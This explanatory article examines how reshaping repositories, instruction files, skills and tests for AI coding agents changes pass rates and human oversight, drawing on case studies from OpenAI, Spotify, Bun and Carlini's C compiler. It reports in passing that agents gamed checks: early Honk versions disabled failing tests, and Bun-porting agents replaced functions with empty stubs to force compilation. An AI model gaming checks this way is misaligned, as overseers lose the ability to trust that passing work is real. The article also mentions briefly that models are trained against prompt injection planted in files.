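# How adapting workplaces to AI agents changes capability measurements and human oversight

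## What a capability score measures

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it work over many steps. It can read files, run commands and respond to the results until it finishes a task. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and write features, and companies in other industries use them to work on documents and records. Some organisations have started to adapt their workplaces to agents by rewriting documentation, reorganising code and changing how they check finished work. An agent may then complete more tasks, or the same tasks for less money, even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone assessing the model's capability, or responsible for the work, needs to know what caused the improvement.

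### From issue to pull request

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a sample task in which a website lets visitors log in without entering a password. Suppose a programmer files this bug as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to an agent.

On the code-hosting site GitHub, that agent might be Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot first creates a separate branch of the repository (the store that holds a project's files and their history) and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person normally reviews before it is added to the project. It then works in a temporary computing environment, saving its changes to the branch, and requests a review at the end. A session can last at most 59 minutes, according to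 GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

Most of the work in such a session is gathering information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for another coding agent, lists typical steps for repairing failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. For the login fault, a test would submit an empty password and pass only if the site refused entry.

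A model needs other software to do any of this. The model itself is a trained network with fixed weights that takes in text and returns text. The software that turns it into an agent is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold, and consists of prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's Codex agent works. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of that to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the earlier text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

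That text has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for one call, input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the window. Harnesses therefore replace a long history with a summary when space runs short, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear in the process. The repository's organization matters for the same reason, because an agent that has to open forty files to find the login code has less room left for the repair than one that finds it in an obviously named folder.

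The repository is part of the environment, which is everything the agent works on and in: files, documents, tests, logs, permissions and the organisation's workflow. An instruction file is a text file in the repository, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that exists mainly to give agents directions for working there, such as which command runs the tests.

The border between harness and environment can be hard to draw. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places repository files and success criteria outside the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, likewise treats an agent as model plus harness, and the environment as a condition of a particular run. The text of an instruction file is therefore part of the environment, but the software that loads it into the context window is part of the harness.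 As a rough test, the environment is whatever would stay if the organisation switched to another vendor's agent. The instruction file would stay, but the first vendor's built-in prompts would not.

Some writers use "harness" more broadly. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) discusses a large application that an OpenAI team built entirely through agents, and counts the knowledge base and code checks in its repository as part of the harness. Under the narrower definition, they are part of the environment. That definition is more useful for separating causes, because the organisation controls its repository while the vendor mostly controls the agent.

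### Four terms, one of them published

Whether an agent repairs the login fault depends on all of these at once:

**success = f(model, harness, environment, task)**

The task is the request plus the criterion for success. Here f is a relationship that nobody can write out, so evaluators can only sample it by running agents. A model's output varies between runs, so the left-hand side is best read as a probability. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, uses similar notation. It defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of model and harness, and each task has its own check that scores the run between 0 and 1.

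A pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes as judged by a fixed test. Over n tasks it estimates the average

(1/n) × [f(m, h, e₁, x₁) + … + f(m, h, eₙ, xₙ)],

where each task x comes with an environment e. Benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, usually supply the files along with the question. The environment then travels inside the task, and a reader of the score has little reason to think about it.

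Zhang and colleagues ran four harnesses with several models and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. So f is not a simple sum of points for the model and points for its surroundings, and subtracting a fixed harness bonus would not isolate the model's own ability.

Published scores usually identify the model but not the harness or environment it was tested in. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to this practice in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, citing a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on the same programming benchmark. By contrast, *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered records, pairs nine models with five harnesses and treats each of the 45 combinations as a separate system, though this does not account for the environment. Hua and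 Lian (2026) report in *WorkWorlds* that most benchmark builders regard choosing the environment's files as preparation that they need neither report nor test.

### Better harness, better environment, easier test

A company's agents might fix 60% of their assigned bugs in spring and 70% in autumn using the same model. The vendor may have shipped a better harness, perhaps with a search tool that finds the login code in two steps instead of ten. Because the improvement is part of the agent, other customers should also see some benefit, though not necessarily as much.

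Or the company may have improved the environment, for example by deleting stale documents and giving folders sensible names. This gain stays in that workplace, where any agent may benefit from it. A forecaster who credited it to the model would wrongly expect to see it at other companies.

Hua and Lian measured how much the environment alone can change an agent's score. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and had two industry experts write eight tasks from real events there. Three agents did each task under two conditions. In one, they had everything that an employee in the relevant job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other, they had only the materials that one of the experts picked for the task, typically about nine. The model, harness, task and grading were the same in both conditions. Over 192 runs, the agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria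 with the full materials and 76.7% with the selected ones.

The difference of 8.7 percentage points has a wide margin of error (1.0 to 15.6), as one would expect from eight tasks at one company, but its cause is clearer. The extra files lowered scores mainly because agents failed to find the right ones. Agents read the necessary evidence for 72.8% of criteria in the full environment and 90.4% in the selected one. Once they had read it, they passed similar shares of criteria, 84.2% and 82.7%.

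Scores also depended on which expert selected the materials. Swapping one expert's folder for the other's, with the task unchanged, changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, a third of the gap between the best and worst of the three agents. On one task, both experts' folders led to lower scores than the full materials, possibly because the experts had left out records needed to interpret the evidence.

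The experts did part of the work by choosing the files, so the 8.7-point gain doesn't show how much a company would benefit from tidying up its shared drive. They knew the task when they chose, and finding the evidence is much of what an employee does. A company can clear out its drive once and benefit for years, but it can't pick the right nine files for a request that nobody has made yet. Although only the environment changed in the formula, the experiment comes close to giving the agent an easier test.

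Tests also change openly, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic describes a type of fault that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grading program checks only one place, so an agent that saves a correct script elsewhere fails. Stating the location in the task would raise the pass rate and make it more accurate, without any change in the agent's ability. Anthropic advises that when a strong model has a pass rate of zero over many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task.

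Defects in a test can also inflate a model's score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's write-up of an Anthropic engineer's advice, describes a comparison in which a newer model appeared clearly better than its predecessor. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test set-up. After the engineer fixed the fault, much of the apparent improvement disappeared. This is one second-hand anecdote, but it shows that a comparison can overstate a model's improvement even when only the model changes.

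### Legible to agents, legible to people

Much of what organisations do for their agents is meant to improve agent legibility, which is how easily an agent can find, read and act on what it needs in an environment. The extra searching in the pharmaceutical company was a result of poor agent legibility. Agents opened files and records 28.6 times per run with the full materials, compared with 15.2 times with the experts' selection. Human legibility is how easily a person can understand what a system does, why its makers built it that way and what has changed.

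Work that helps agents often helps people too. An accurate description of the login rules and a test that fails with a clear message are useful to both an agent and a new colleague. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, remarks that people keep finding that "what's good for humans is good for AI" in programming tools. Agents can also leave a better record of their work than people do. GitHub points out that when its agent works on the site, every step goes into a commit (a saved change) and people can view it in the logs, whereas decisions made in a programmer's private session with an assistant are lost unless someone records them.

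Changes that help agents can fail to help people, because the two have different weaknesses. In Claude Code, each session starts with a fresh context window, so an agent has to relearn the project's conventions from the instruction file or from notes saved earlier, but it can read a long log in moments. A programmer who has been on the project for years already knows the conventions, but cannot read every log and depends on explanations of why things are as they are. A team that cuts its documentation down to terse rules may help its agents but leave the next human maintainer without those explanations. Böckeler, an experienced practitioner, expects developers' tastes to matter less once they no longer handle the code directly, and thinks teams might choose their technologies for "AI-friendliness". No measurements support this forecast yet.

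### The dishwasher's box

The idea that machines succeed where people have rearranged the world for them predates language-model agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this rearranging "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that people had been building envelopes around their machines for decades without fully realising it. He attributed driverless vehicles' growing ability to get around to surroundings that had become better suited to their limited abilities.

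*What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) uses the dishwasher to illustrate enveloping, which means fitting an environment to a machine's abilities. Engineers build a waterproof box around a few simple mechanisms instead of a humanoid robot that washes dishes at the sink. Warehouses laid out for robots follow the same logic. An airport shuttle can plausibly drive itself because an airport is a controlled place, whereas the school bus in Floridi's village has to cope with snow and missing signals. On this view, enveloping turns a difficult problem, which takes skill, into a merely complex one, which takes many computational steps that machines handle well.

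A dishwasher needs both its mechanism and its box to clean plates, and no buyer concludes from the clean plates that the machine could wash up in a sink. Readers of agent benchmarks rather easily conclude that an agent would do as well outside the environment prepared for it. The comparison is limited, because a dishwasher is useless without its box, while the agents in the pharmaceutical company met two thirds of the criteria using files that nobody had arranged for them. Floridi allows for this, saying that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping. If that holds for agents, reshaping their environment should matter less as models improve. The evidence from Hua and Lian is mixed. Their strongest agent gained about 6 points from the selected files and the middle one nearly 13, but the weakest gained only 7.

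Envelopes can harm or protect the people around the machine. Floridi warned in 2011 that technologies might shape physical and conceptual surroundings until people had to adjust to the machines, because nothing else would make things work. *AI and the path to envelopment* proposes using envelopes to protect people when an AI system is too opaque to explain. The system would be confined to a small environment where it can do its job without harming anyone, provided people know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. In a repository reshaped for agents, strict permissions and good tests would limit what an agent can break, but organising a million lines of code to suit the agent could leave staff unable to judge what is inside.

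When an organisation rebuilds its workplace and its agents get more done, it is still unclear how much of the gain comes from the model and would show up in a forecast or safety evaluation carried out elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the people responsible for the system still understand it well enough to catch the agents' mistakes.

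## A repository rebuilt for agents

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), the report Böckeler was responding to, describes the next five months. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the application, its tests, the documentation and the first version of its own instruction file. By February 2026, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and later seven did. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers have used the product, a desktop application.

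The rule was Lopopolo's idea. His group develops products for deploying agents in companies, and he explained in Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that he thought such agents should be able to do everything he does. If he couldn't write code, he would have to get the agent to do it. For the first month and a half, the work went about ten times slower than if he had done it by hand. The team blamed the environment, which lacked the tools and structure the agent needed. When Codex failed at something, the engineers usually asked what was missing and had Codex add it to the repository, rather than just telling it to try again.

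### Each change and the failure behind it

The team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, which didn't work. The file took up room in the context window that the agent needed for the task and the code. It marked so many rules as important that the agent missed some that mattered. Rules went out of date, and no program could easily check one long block of text for errors. The replacement is about 100 lines long and is a table of contents for a folder called docs. The agent gets the short file at the start and opens the longer documents when a task requires them. Lopopolo doesn't report pass rates with and without either file, as controlled tests of instruction files do.

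The docs folder is the official record of the team's decisions. It holds design documents, product specifications, plans with progress logs, and quality grades for each part of the application. Codex couldn't see a Google document, a conversation in the chat service Slack or anything an engineer merely remembered, so an agreement reached in chat had no effect on its work until someone wrote it into the repository. In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo describes an alert that went off because a network call had no time limit. He would ask Codex to fix that call and to add a rule to the reliability document requiring time limits on all network calls. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and link to one another, and a scheduled agent looks for passages that no longer match the code.

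Documentation alone didn't keep the code consistent. Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones, and engineers who each run many agents can easily get in one another's way. The team therefore divided each business area of the application into fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that scan code for broken rules, reject anything else. Lopopolo says most companies postpone this sort of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. The application now has about 500 packages, which he concedes would normally be excessive for seven people.

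The team's linter error messages also include instructions for fixing the code, along with the rule it broke. In his talk *How to Build Software When Humans Steer, Agents Execute*, Lopopolo points out that an error message arrives just after the mistake, when the agent may already have lost its earlier instructions. To save space in the context window, the team wrapped its test commands in a script that prints only the failures.

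As the agents produced more code, the engineers could no longer test it all by hand. They enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change and operate it through a browser's debugging interface. Codex can reproduce a reported fault, repair it, restart the application and confirm that the fault has gone. Each copy has its own temporary store of logs and performance measurements, which Codex can search. It made sense to ask Codex to get the start-up time below 800 milliseconds only once it could measure the time itself. Lopopolo spent about half an afternoon setting up the logs.

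Agents still copied bad patterns, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Then they wrote their preferences as mechanical rules, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and scheduled agents to find violations and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. The team has handed nearly all review of other changes to agents, and it accepts code that doesn't match human stylistic preferences as long as it is correct and later agents can work with it.

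Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), a fuller article that replaced the earlier memo, sorts such changes into guides and sensors. Guides, such as the short instruction file and the docs folder, steer an agent before it acts. Sensors, such as the linters, the searchable logs and the running application, let it detect and correct mistakes afterwards. Böckeler argues that an agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, while one with only guides gets no feedback on whether the rules worked. Some sensors are ordinary programs that run in seconds and give the same answer every time. Others are models that review the agent's work, which can judge meaning but cost more and vary from run to run.

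### A tenth of the time

Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. Nobody built the same product by hand, so the figure of about four years for doing so is hypothetical, while the five months the team took are real. If the slow first month and a half really went at a tenth of hand speed, the other three and a half months must have averaged about fourteen times hand speed for the estimate to hold. Nearly all of the gain would then have come in those later months, when the repository was better equipped but the models were also better and the team was larger.

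The models changed repeatedly. According to the report, GPT-5 generated the first files. In the interview, Lopopolo recalls starting with a weaker model, Codex Mini, then using every release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which came out after the report. One upgrade gives a rough idea of how much the model contributed. At the end of December, the engineers were each merging about 3.5 pull requests per day. When they returned from the holidays to GPT-5.2, with "no other work on the repository", the rate rose to between 5 and 10, or 1.4 to 2.9 times as many.

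This comparison relies on one person's recollection, pull requests differ in size, and the Codex harness may have changed in the same weeks. It is still the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this case, and it suggests that the model caused the increase. But the team had already spent four months preparing the repository when GPT-5.2 arrived, so the increase doesn't show what the model would have done in an ordinary repository.

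Upgrades could also undo earlier preparation. By the time GPT-5.3 came out, the harness could run commands in the background, and the agent became less likely to wait for slow ones. The team replaced its build system, the software that assembles the finished program, three times in a week until a build took less than a minute. Part of the environment was fitted to one particular model and harness, so a company that copied it with a different agent might not get the same benefit.

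The totals are also hard to interpret. A million lines of code measures volume, and Codex sometimes added lines by rewriting parts of public libraries that a human team would have imported, because this took less work than working around the libraries' behaviour. Some of the 1,500 pull requests fixed problems left by earlier ones. Saving time also cost money. Latent Space puts the usage at a billion tokens a day, worth roughly $2,000 to $3,000 at market rates, and the team had no usage limits.

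Lopopolo warns that the agent's ability to take a feature from request to merge depends heavily on this repository, and that nobody should expect it elsewhere "without similar investment". In the interview he adds that the project started from scratch and doesn't have to meet the reliability standards of infrastructure. A person still tries out the application before each release. After only five months of work, the team can't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

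Böckeler pointed out early on that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also complained that the measures in the report concern the code's internal quality, with little about verifying that the product does what it should. This is slightly harsh, since Codex operates the application to confirm its repairs. But Codex also wrote the tests, and Lopopolo doesn't say how many faults reached users. In the later article, Böckeler says that people who give agents a lot of freedom generally put too much faith in AI-written tests, and calls the checking of behaviour "the elephant in the room".

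Böckeler also doubted whether owners of older code could follow OpenAI's example, because such code is often so inconsistent that adding strict checks would be like running an analysis tool on it for the first time and getting more alerts than they could handle. Lopopolo is more optimistic. He says, without giving figures, that people have given his report to a coding agent, asked it to make their repository like the one described, and found this "wildly effective".

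### Spotify, Bun and a C compiler

Three other first-hand accounts cover projects where people had more in place beforehand. Spotify built an agent called Honk for migrations, changes that a company has to repeat across many existing repositories. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. All three projects ended up using Anthropic's Claude. None of the accounts has a comparison group, and every author's employer has something to sell. Carlini works at Anthropic, which also owns Bun, and Spotify offers Honk to other companies.

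| Project | What people supplied | What the agents did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honk | A system for changing thousands of repositories, standard technologies, build and test tools | Rewrote code in each repository, including cases too irregular for scripts | 1,000 merged pull requests in ten days |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of working Zig, tests with over a million assertions, a translation guide | Translated 1,448 files and repaired them until the tests passed | Merged after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 |
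| C compiler | Existing compiler test suites, an established compiler to check against | Designed and wrote the compiler | 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000 |

Spotify comes closest to answering the doubt about older code, but it had spent years standardising its code before it had any agents. Its Fleet Management system, which runs a script across many repositories and opens a pull request in each, had been producing about half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). Spotify's agent, Honk, replaced the script but left the rest of the process unchanged, from choosing the repositories to getting the changes reviewed. Scripts could already migrate 70% of the code in under a week, according to a talk by two Spotify engineers reported in InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). Agents took on the remaining 30%, where exceptions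 were common. One script for updating Java dependencies had grown past 20,000 lines to handle such exceptions.

Early versions of Honk would disable a failing test or switch to an older version of Java to make a build succeed. To prevent this, according to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), Honk has to pass a set of automatic checks before it can open a pull request. These checks return only the relevant lines of an error. A second model then compares the change with the original request. The second model rejected about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrected itself in half of those. Spotify says that without such feedback the agents often produced code that didn't work. However, it admits in an earlier part of the same series that the team was "flying mostly by intuition" and had no structured way to compare prompts or models.

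The company later removed the judge because the judge had blocked too many valid changes and, as the models improved, verification steps in the prompt were enough. The removal fits Floridi's view that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping, though the judge was only one part of the envelope.

A migration of datasets shows more about the environment, because the same agent faced different kinds of code. About 1,800 data pipelines depended on two datasets that Spotify wanted to retire. The pipelines used three frameworks. Code in two of them looked much the same across the company, but the third, Scio, let teams write in their own way. The team rolled out 240 automated pull requests for the two uniform frameworks, according to a later instalment on dataset migrations. It gave up on automating the Scio migrations because no prompt could cover all the variations. It also didn't help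 that Honk couldn't look up documentation or data formats for itself at the time. Spotify says the project saved ten engineering weeks, but that is also its estimate for doing the entire migration by hand, including the Scio pipelines that Honk didn't migrate.

Honk's results also depended on its instructions. The team first had Claude adapt a migration guide written for human engineers, and Honk then guessed which old data field corresponded to which new one, often wrongly. Once the team listed every correspondence in tables, Honk did well in most repositories. Repositories that used the two uniform frameworks rarely contained automated tests, so Honk couldn't check its work there, and the teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand.

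Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* says that agents do "measurably worse" in its more fragmented code, but doesn't publish the measurements. Its figures also don't separate the effect of the environment from the effects of other changes. Honk's output rose about ninefold in six months, from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in ten days. During that time, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the use of AI tools at Spotify jumped around the time of its release. Spotify also gave employees new ways to start the agent, including from Slack.

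Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript instead of Zig, so the same tests could check the Rust version unchanged. This was the most useful preparation for the rewrite, although it was accidental. The existing program also served as an exact specification, since every Rust file had to behave like the Zig file it replaced. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Agents then wrote a second file recording how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which is information that Rust requires but Zig leaves to the programmer to track. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

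Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at first they overwrote one another's changes. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work. The tests caught most mistakes, but the port still introduced 19 known faults. In one, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive, so that version broke even though the test version worked.

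Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for this port, and that Bun would never have attempted it that way. The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. Security reviews and repairs continued afterward. In July the new version was still available only as a preview, though Claude Code had been using it since June. Sumner credits a pre-release version of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and a Claude Code feature that coordinates many agents. Without that feature, he would have had to write his own harness. The model, the harness and the environment all contributed, and there was no comparison run without one of them.

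For the C compiler, Carlini put most of his effort into the environment, and had to keep reminding himself that he was writing tests for Claude, not a person. The tests print a few lines and send the details to a file, with the word ERROR on the same line as the reason so that a text search finds both. Because Claude can't tell time and will run tests for hours, a fast option runs only 1% or 10% of them. New features eventually started to break old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes.

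One episode isolates an effect of the environment fairly well. Sixteen agents could work in parallel as long as there were many separate failing tests. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was instead one enormous task. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' work, so fifteen of the sixteen added nothing. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in that selection, so each agent could work on different files. He changed only the test and kept the same model and number of agents. This method requires a finished, trusted version of the product being built, which few developers have and OpenAI's team certainly didn't.

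The model mattered as well. Carlini has used the same project to test each model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. Carlini doesn't say how much he changed the tests and instructions between attempts, so some of the progress may be due to those changes.

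*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) relays an outside review by Chris Lattner, an authority on compilers, who was generally impressed. The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but the code it produces runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It uses GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs because its own code for that stage is too large. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, with only partial success, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

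## Instruction files and documentation

An instruction file, like the short AGENTS.md that OpenAI's team settled on, is an easy way to adapt a repository to agents. More than 60,000 public repositories now have one. Most controlled tests have found that these files make little difference to how many tasks agents complete. The exceptions show what a file has to contain to be useful.

An instruction file affects an agent only through the context window. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code starts a session by copying the text of CLAUDE.md into a message before the programmer's request, with a preamble telling the model to follow the instructions exactly. Codex puts AGENTS.md in the same kind of message, without the emphasis. The agent sees the code later, in pieces, as the output of commands that open files. Developers train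 models to rank instructions above such output so that text planted in a file or web page can't take over the agent. As a result, the model gives a line in the instruction file more weight than the code it describes.

The file also takes up room in the context window in every session, even when it is irrelevant to the task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 public repositories, where developers' files averaged 641 words and the longest had about 2,000. Even the longest would fill little of a 256,000-token context window, the size of one model's in the study. The agent's actions in response to the file take up more room. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

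### No file, a generated file or a developer's file

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents that follow a file also complete more tasks. They gave four agents the same programming tasks under up to three conditions: with no file, with a file an agent had generated using its vendor's recommended command, and with the file the repository's developers had written. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of issues in popular Python projects. Those projects had no developer-written files, so the team built a second benchmark, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from the 12 lesser-known repositories. Each agent tried each task once. The table gives the pass rates on CTXBench.

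| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, generated files lowered the pass rate by about 2 points on CTXBench and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. The 2.4-point gain has a p-value of 0.21, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the files had no effect. The only significant difference in pass rate was between developers' files and generated ones, with developers' files about 4 points higher.

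The increase in cost is much better established. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by as much as 19%. Agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When the team deleted the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench fell from 47 to 37 cents per task, with no significant change in its pass rate.

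The current version of the study finds no significant reduction in task success for either kind of file, but an earlier version made a stronger claim. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites it as finding that the files "tend to reduce task success", and *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) still described it that way in October.

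Most of the files contained an overview of the repository, which vendors recommend to help agents navigate it. Agents needed about as many steps to reach the first relevant file with an overview as without one. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps with one, because it kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although the text was already in its context window.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the files saved time. They took 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, reset each repository to its state before the change, and had Codex redo the work with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. The file cut the median running time from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median total barely changed, because most of the tokens an agent processes are input.

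The two studies used different tasks and measured different things. Lulla and colleagues chose only small changes, of at most 100 lines and five files, and only repositories whose instruction files described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that such a description saves the agent some exploring, but the step counts reported by Gloaguen and colleagues are evidence against this explanation. An agent can also finish sooner by checking less. Lulla and colleagues looked through 50 of the results for obvious failures but didn't measure correctness, so nobody knows whether the faster runs were as good.

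### Information the agent can't find in the code

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile these results by running Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python repositories, for a total of 288 runs. Claude Code passed 55.6% of runs with the full file in its context and 53.3% without it. Codex passed 56.9% with the file and 58.8% without it. These small differences are weak evidence that the files have no effect, because in Khatri's simulation the experiment missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

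Khatri's examination of the failures is more useful. In runs that failed only a few tests, the agents had made programming mistakes that no fact about the repository would have prevented. For example, one task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request failed. When Khatri reran this task and a similar one, adding the real AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass.

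One line in the files did seem to help. In a repository called opshin, AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by waiting that long. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the typical attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Claude Code didn't complete more tasks, however, and Codex's running time didn't change. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

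In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) tested more directly whether documentation helps by supplying missing information. They had a model write descriptions of source files, and improved its instructions until another model could rebuild the files from the descriptions alone. Then they hid a source file from an agent and asked it to resolve an issue in that file. On average, the agent's code passed 8% of the tests when the agent had only the issue, and 71% when it also had the improved description.

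The benefit disappeared once the agent could read the code. On 58 tasks, the agent resolved 33 with the issue alone, 29 with a short description added, and 30 with notes retrieved from earlier tasks. Longer descriptions may make results worse. In a test of 15 tasks with a stronger model, the agent resolved 9 with the issue alone, 8 with a short description, and 4 with a full description. Arman and Molybog explain that a complete description of a readable file can lead the agent to rewrite the file when a small repair would do.

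Arman and Molybog included a positive control, a treatment already known to work, to show that their test could have detected a benefit. They used the retrieved notes, which the benchmark's developers had reported to be helpful. The agent resolved 15 of 29 tasks with the notes and 14 without them, a difference too small to show that the test is sensitive. In a parallel run, it resolved 16 tasks with the short description and 15 without it, and Arman and Molybog treated that difference as indistinguishable from zero. On the 58 tasks, the agent did slightly worse with the notes than without them. The better evidence against a large benefit from the description is that the agent resolved only one of those 58 tasks with it but not without it, and five without it but not with it.

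Arman and Molybog also give the clearest example of an entry that helps. They wrote a small program that decides who may access a file by going through a list of rules and applying the first that matches. The intended policy was to apply rules in order of priority and, where two have equal priority, to let a rule denying access override one allowing it. Nothing in the code indicates this. When they asked a weak model to add a function that follows the policy, it failed in all three attempts without a description of the policy and succeeded in all three with one. Documentation generated from the code by another tool, OpenWiki, didn't help because it accurately described what the program did rather than the intended policy.

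This explains much of the difference between generated and developer-written files. A model that writes an instruction file from the repository can include only what is already there, and the agent can read that itself. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all other documentation from the CTXBench repositories after generating the files. The generated files then improved pass rates by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files.

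### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts and examples, that stays out of the context window until the agent opens it for a task. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), skills written by people had a much larger effect than instruction files had in the studies above. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, they raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which covers ordinary programming much more than subjects such as scientific signal processing.

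These figures probably overstate the benefit of a typical skill, because the team building the benchmark rejected tasks on which the skill made no difference to agents' performance. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, their pass rates fell 8 to 12 points below those with no skill. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and some confidently wrote incorrect guidance. *Skill∞* (2026) found a smaller loss on the same benchmark, from 45.5% to 42.9%, but its method of repeatedly revising a skill reached 60.7%, above the 56.4% for skills written by people. Models can therefore produce useful guidance by revising it repeatedly, but apparently not by only writing down what they already know.

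*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. It derived ten tasks from each skill, which should favour the skills, and ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and harness. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Only four skills helped significantly and two did harm. At a 5% threshold, about five of the 98 skills would show a significant effect by chance alone, so most of these six results need repeating.

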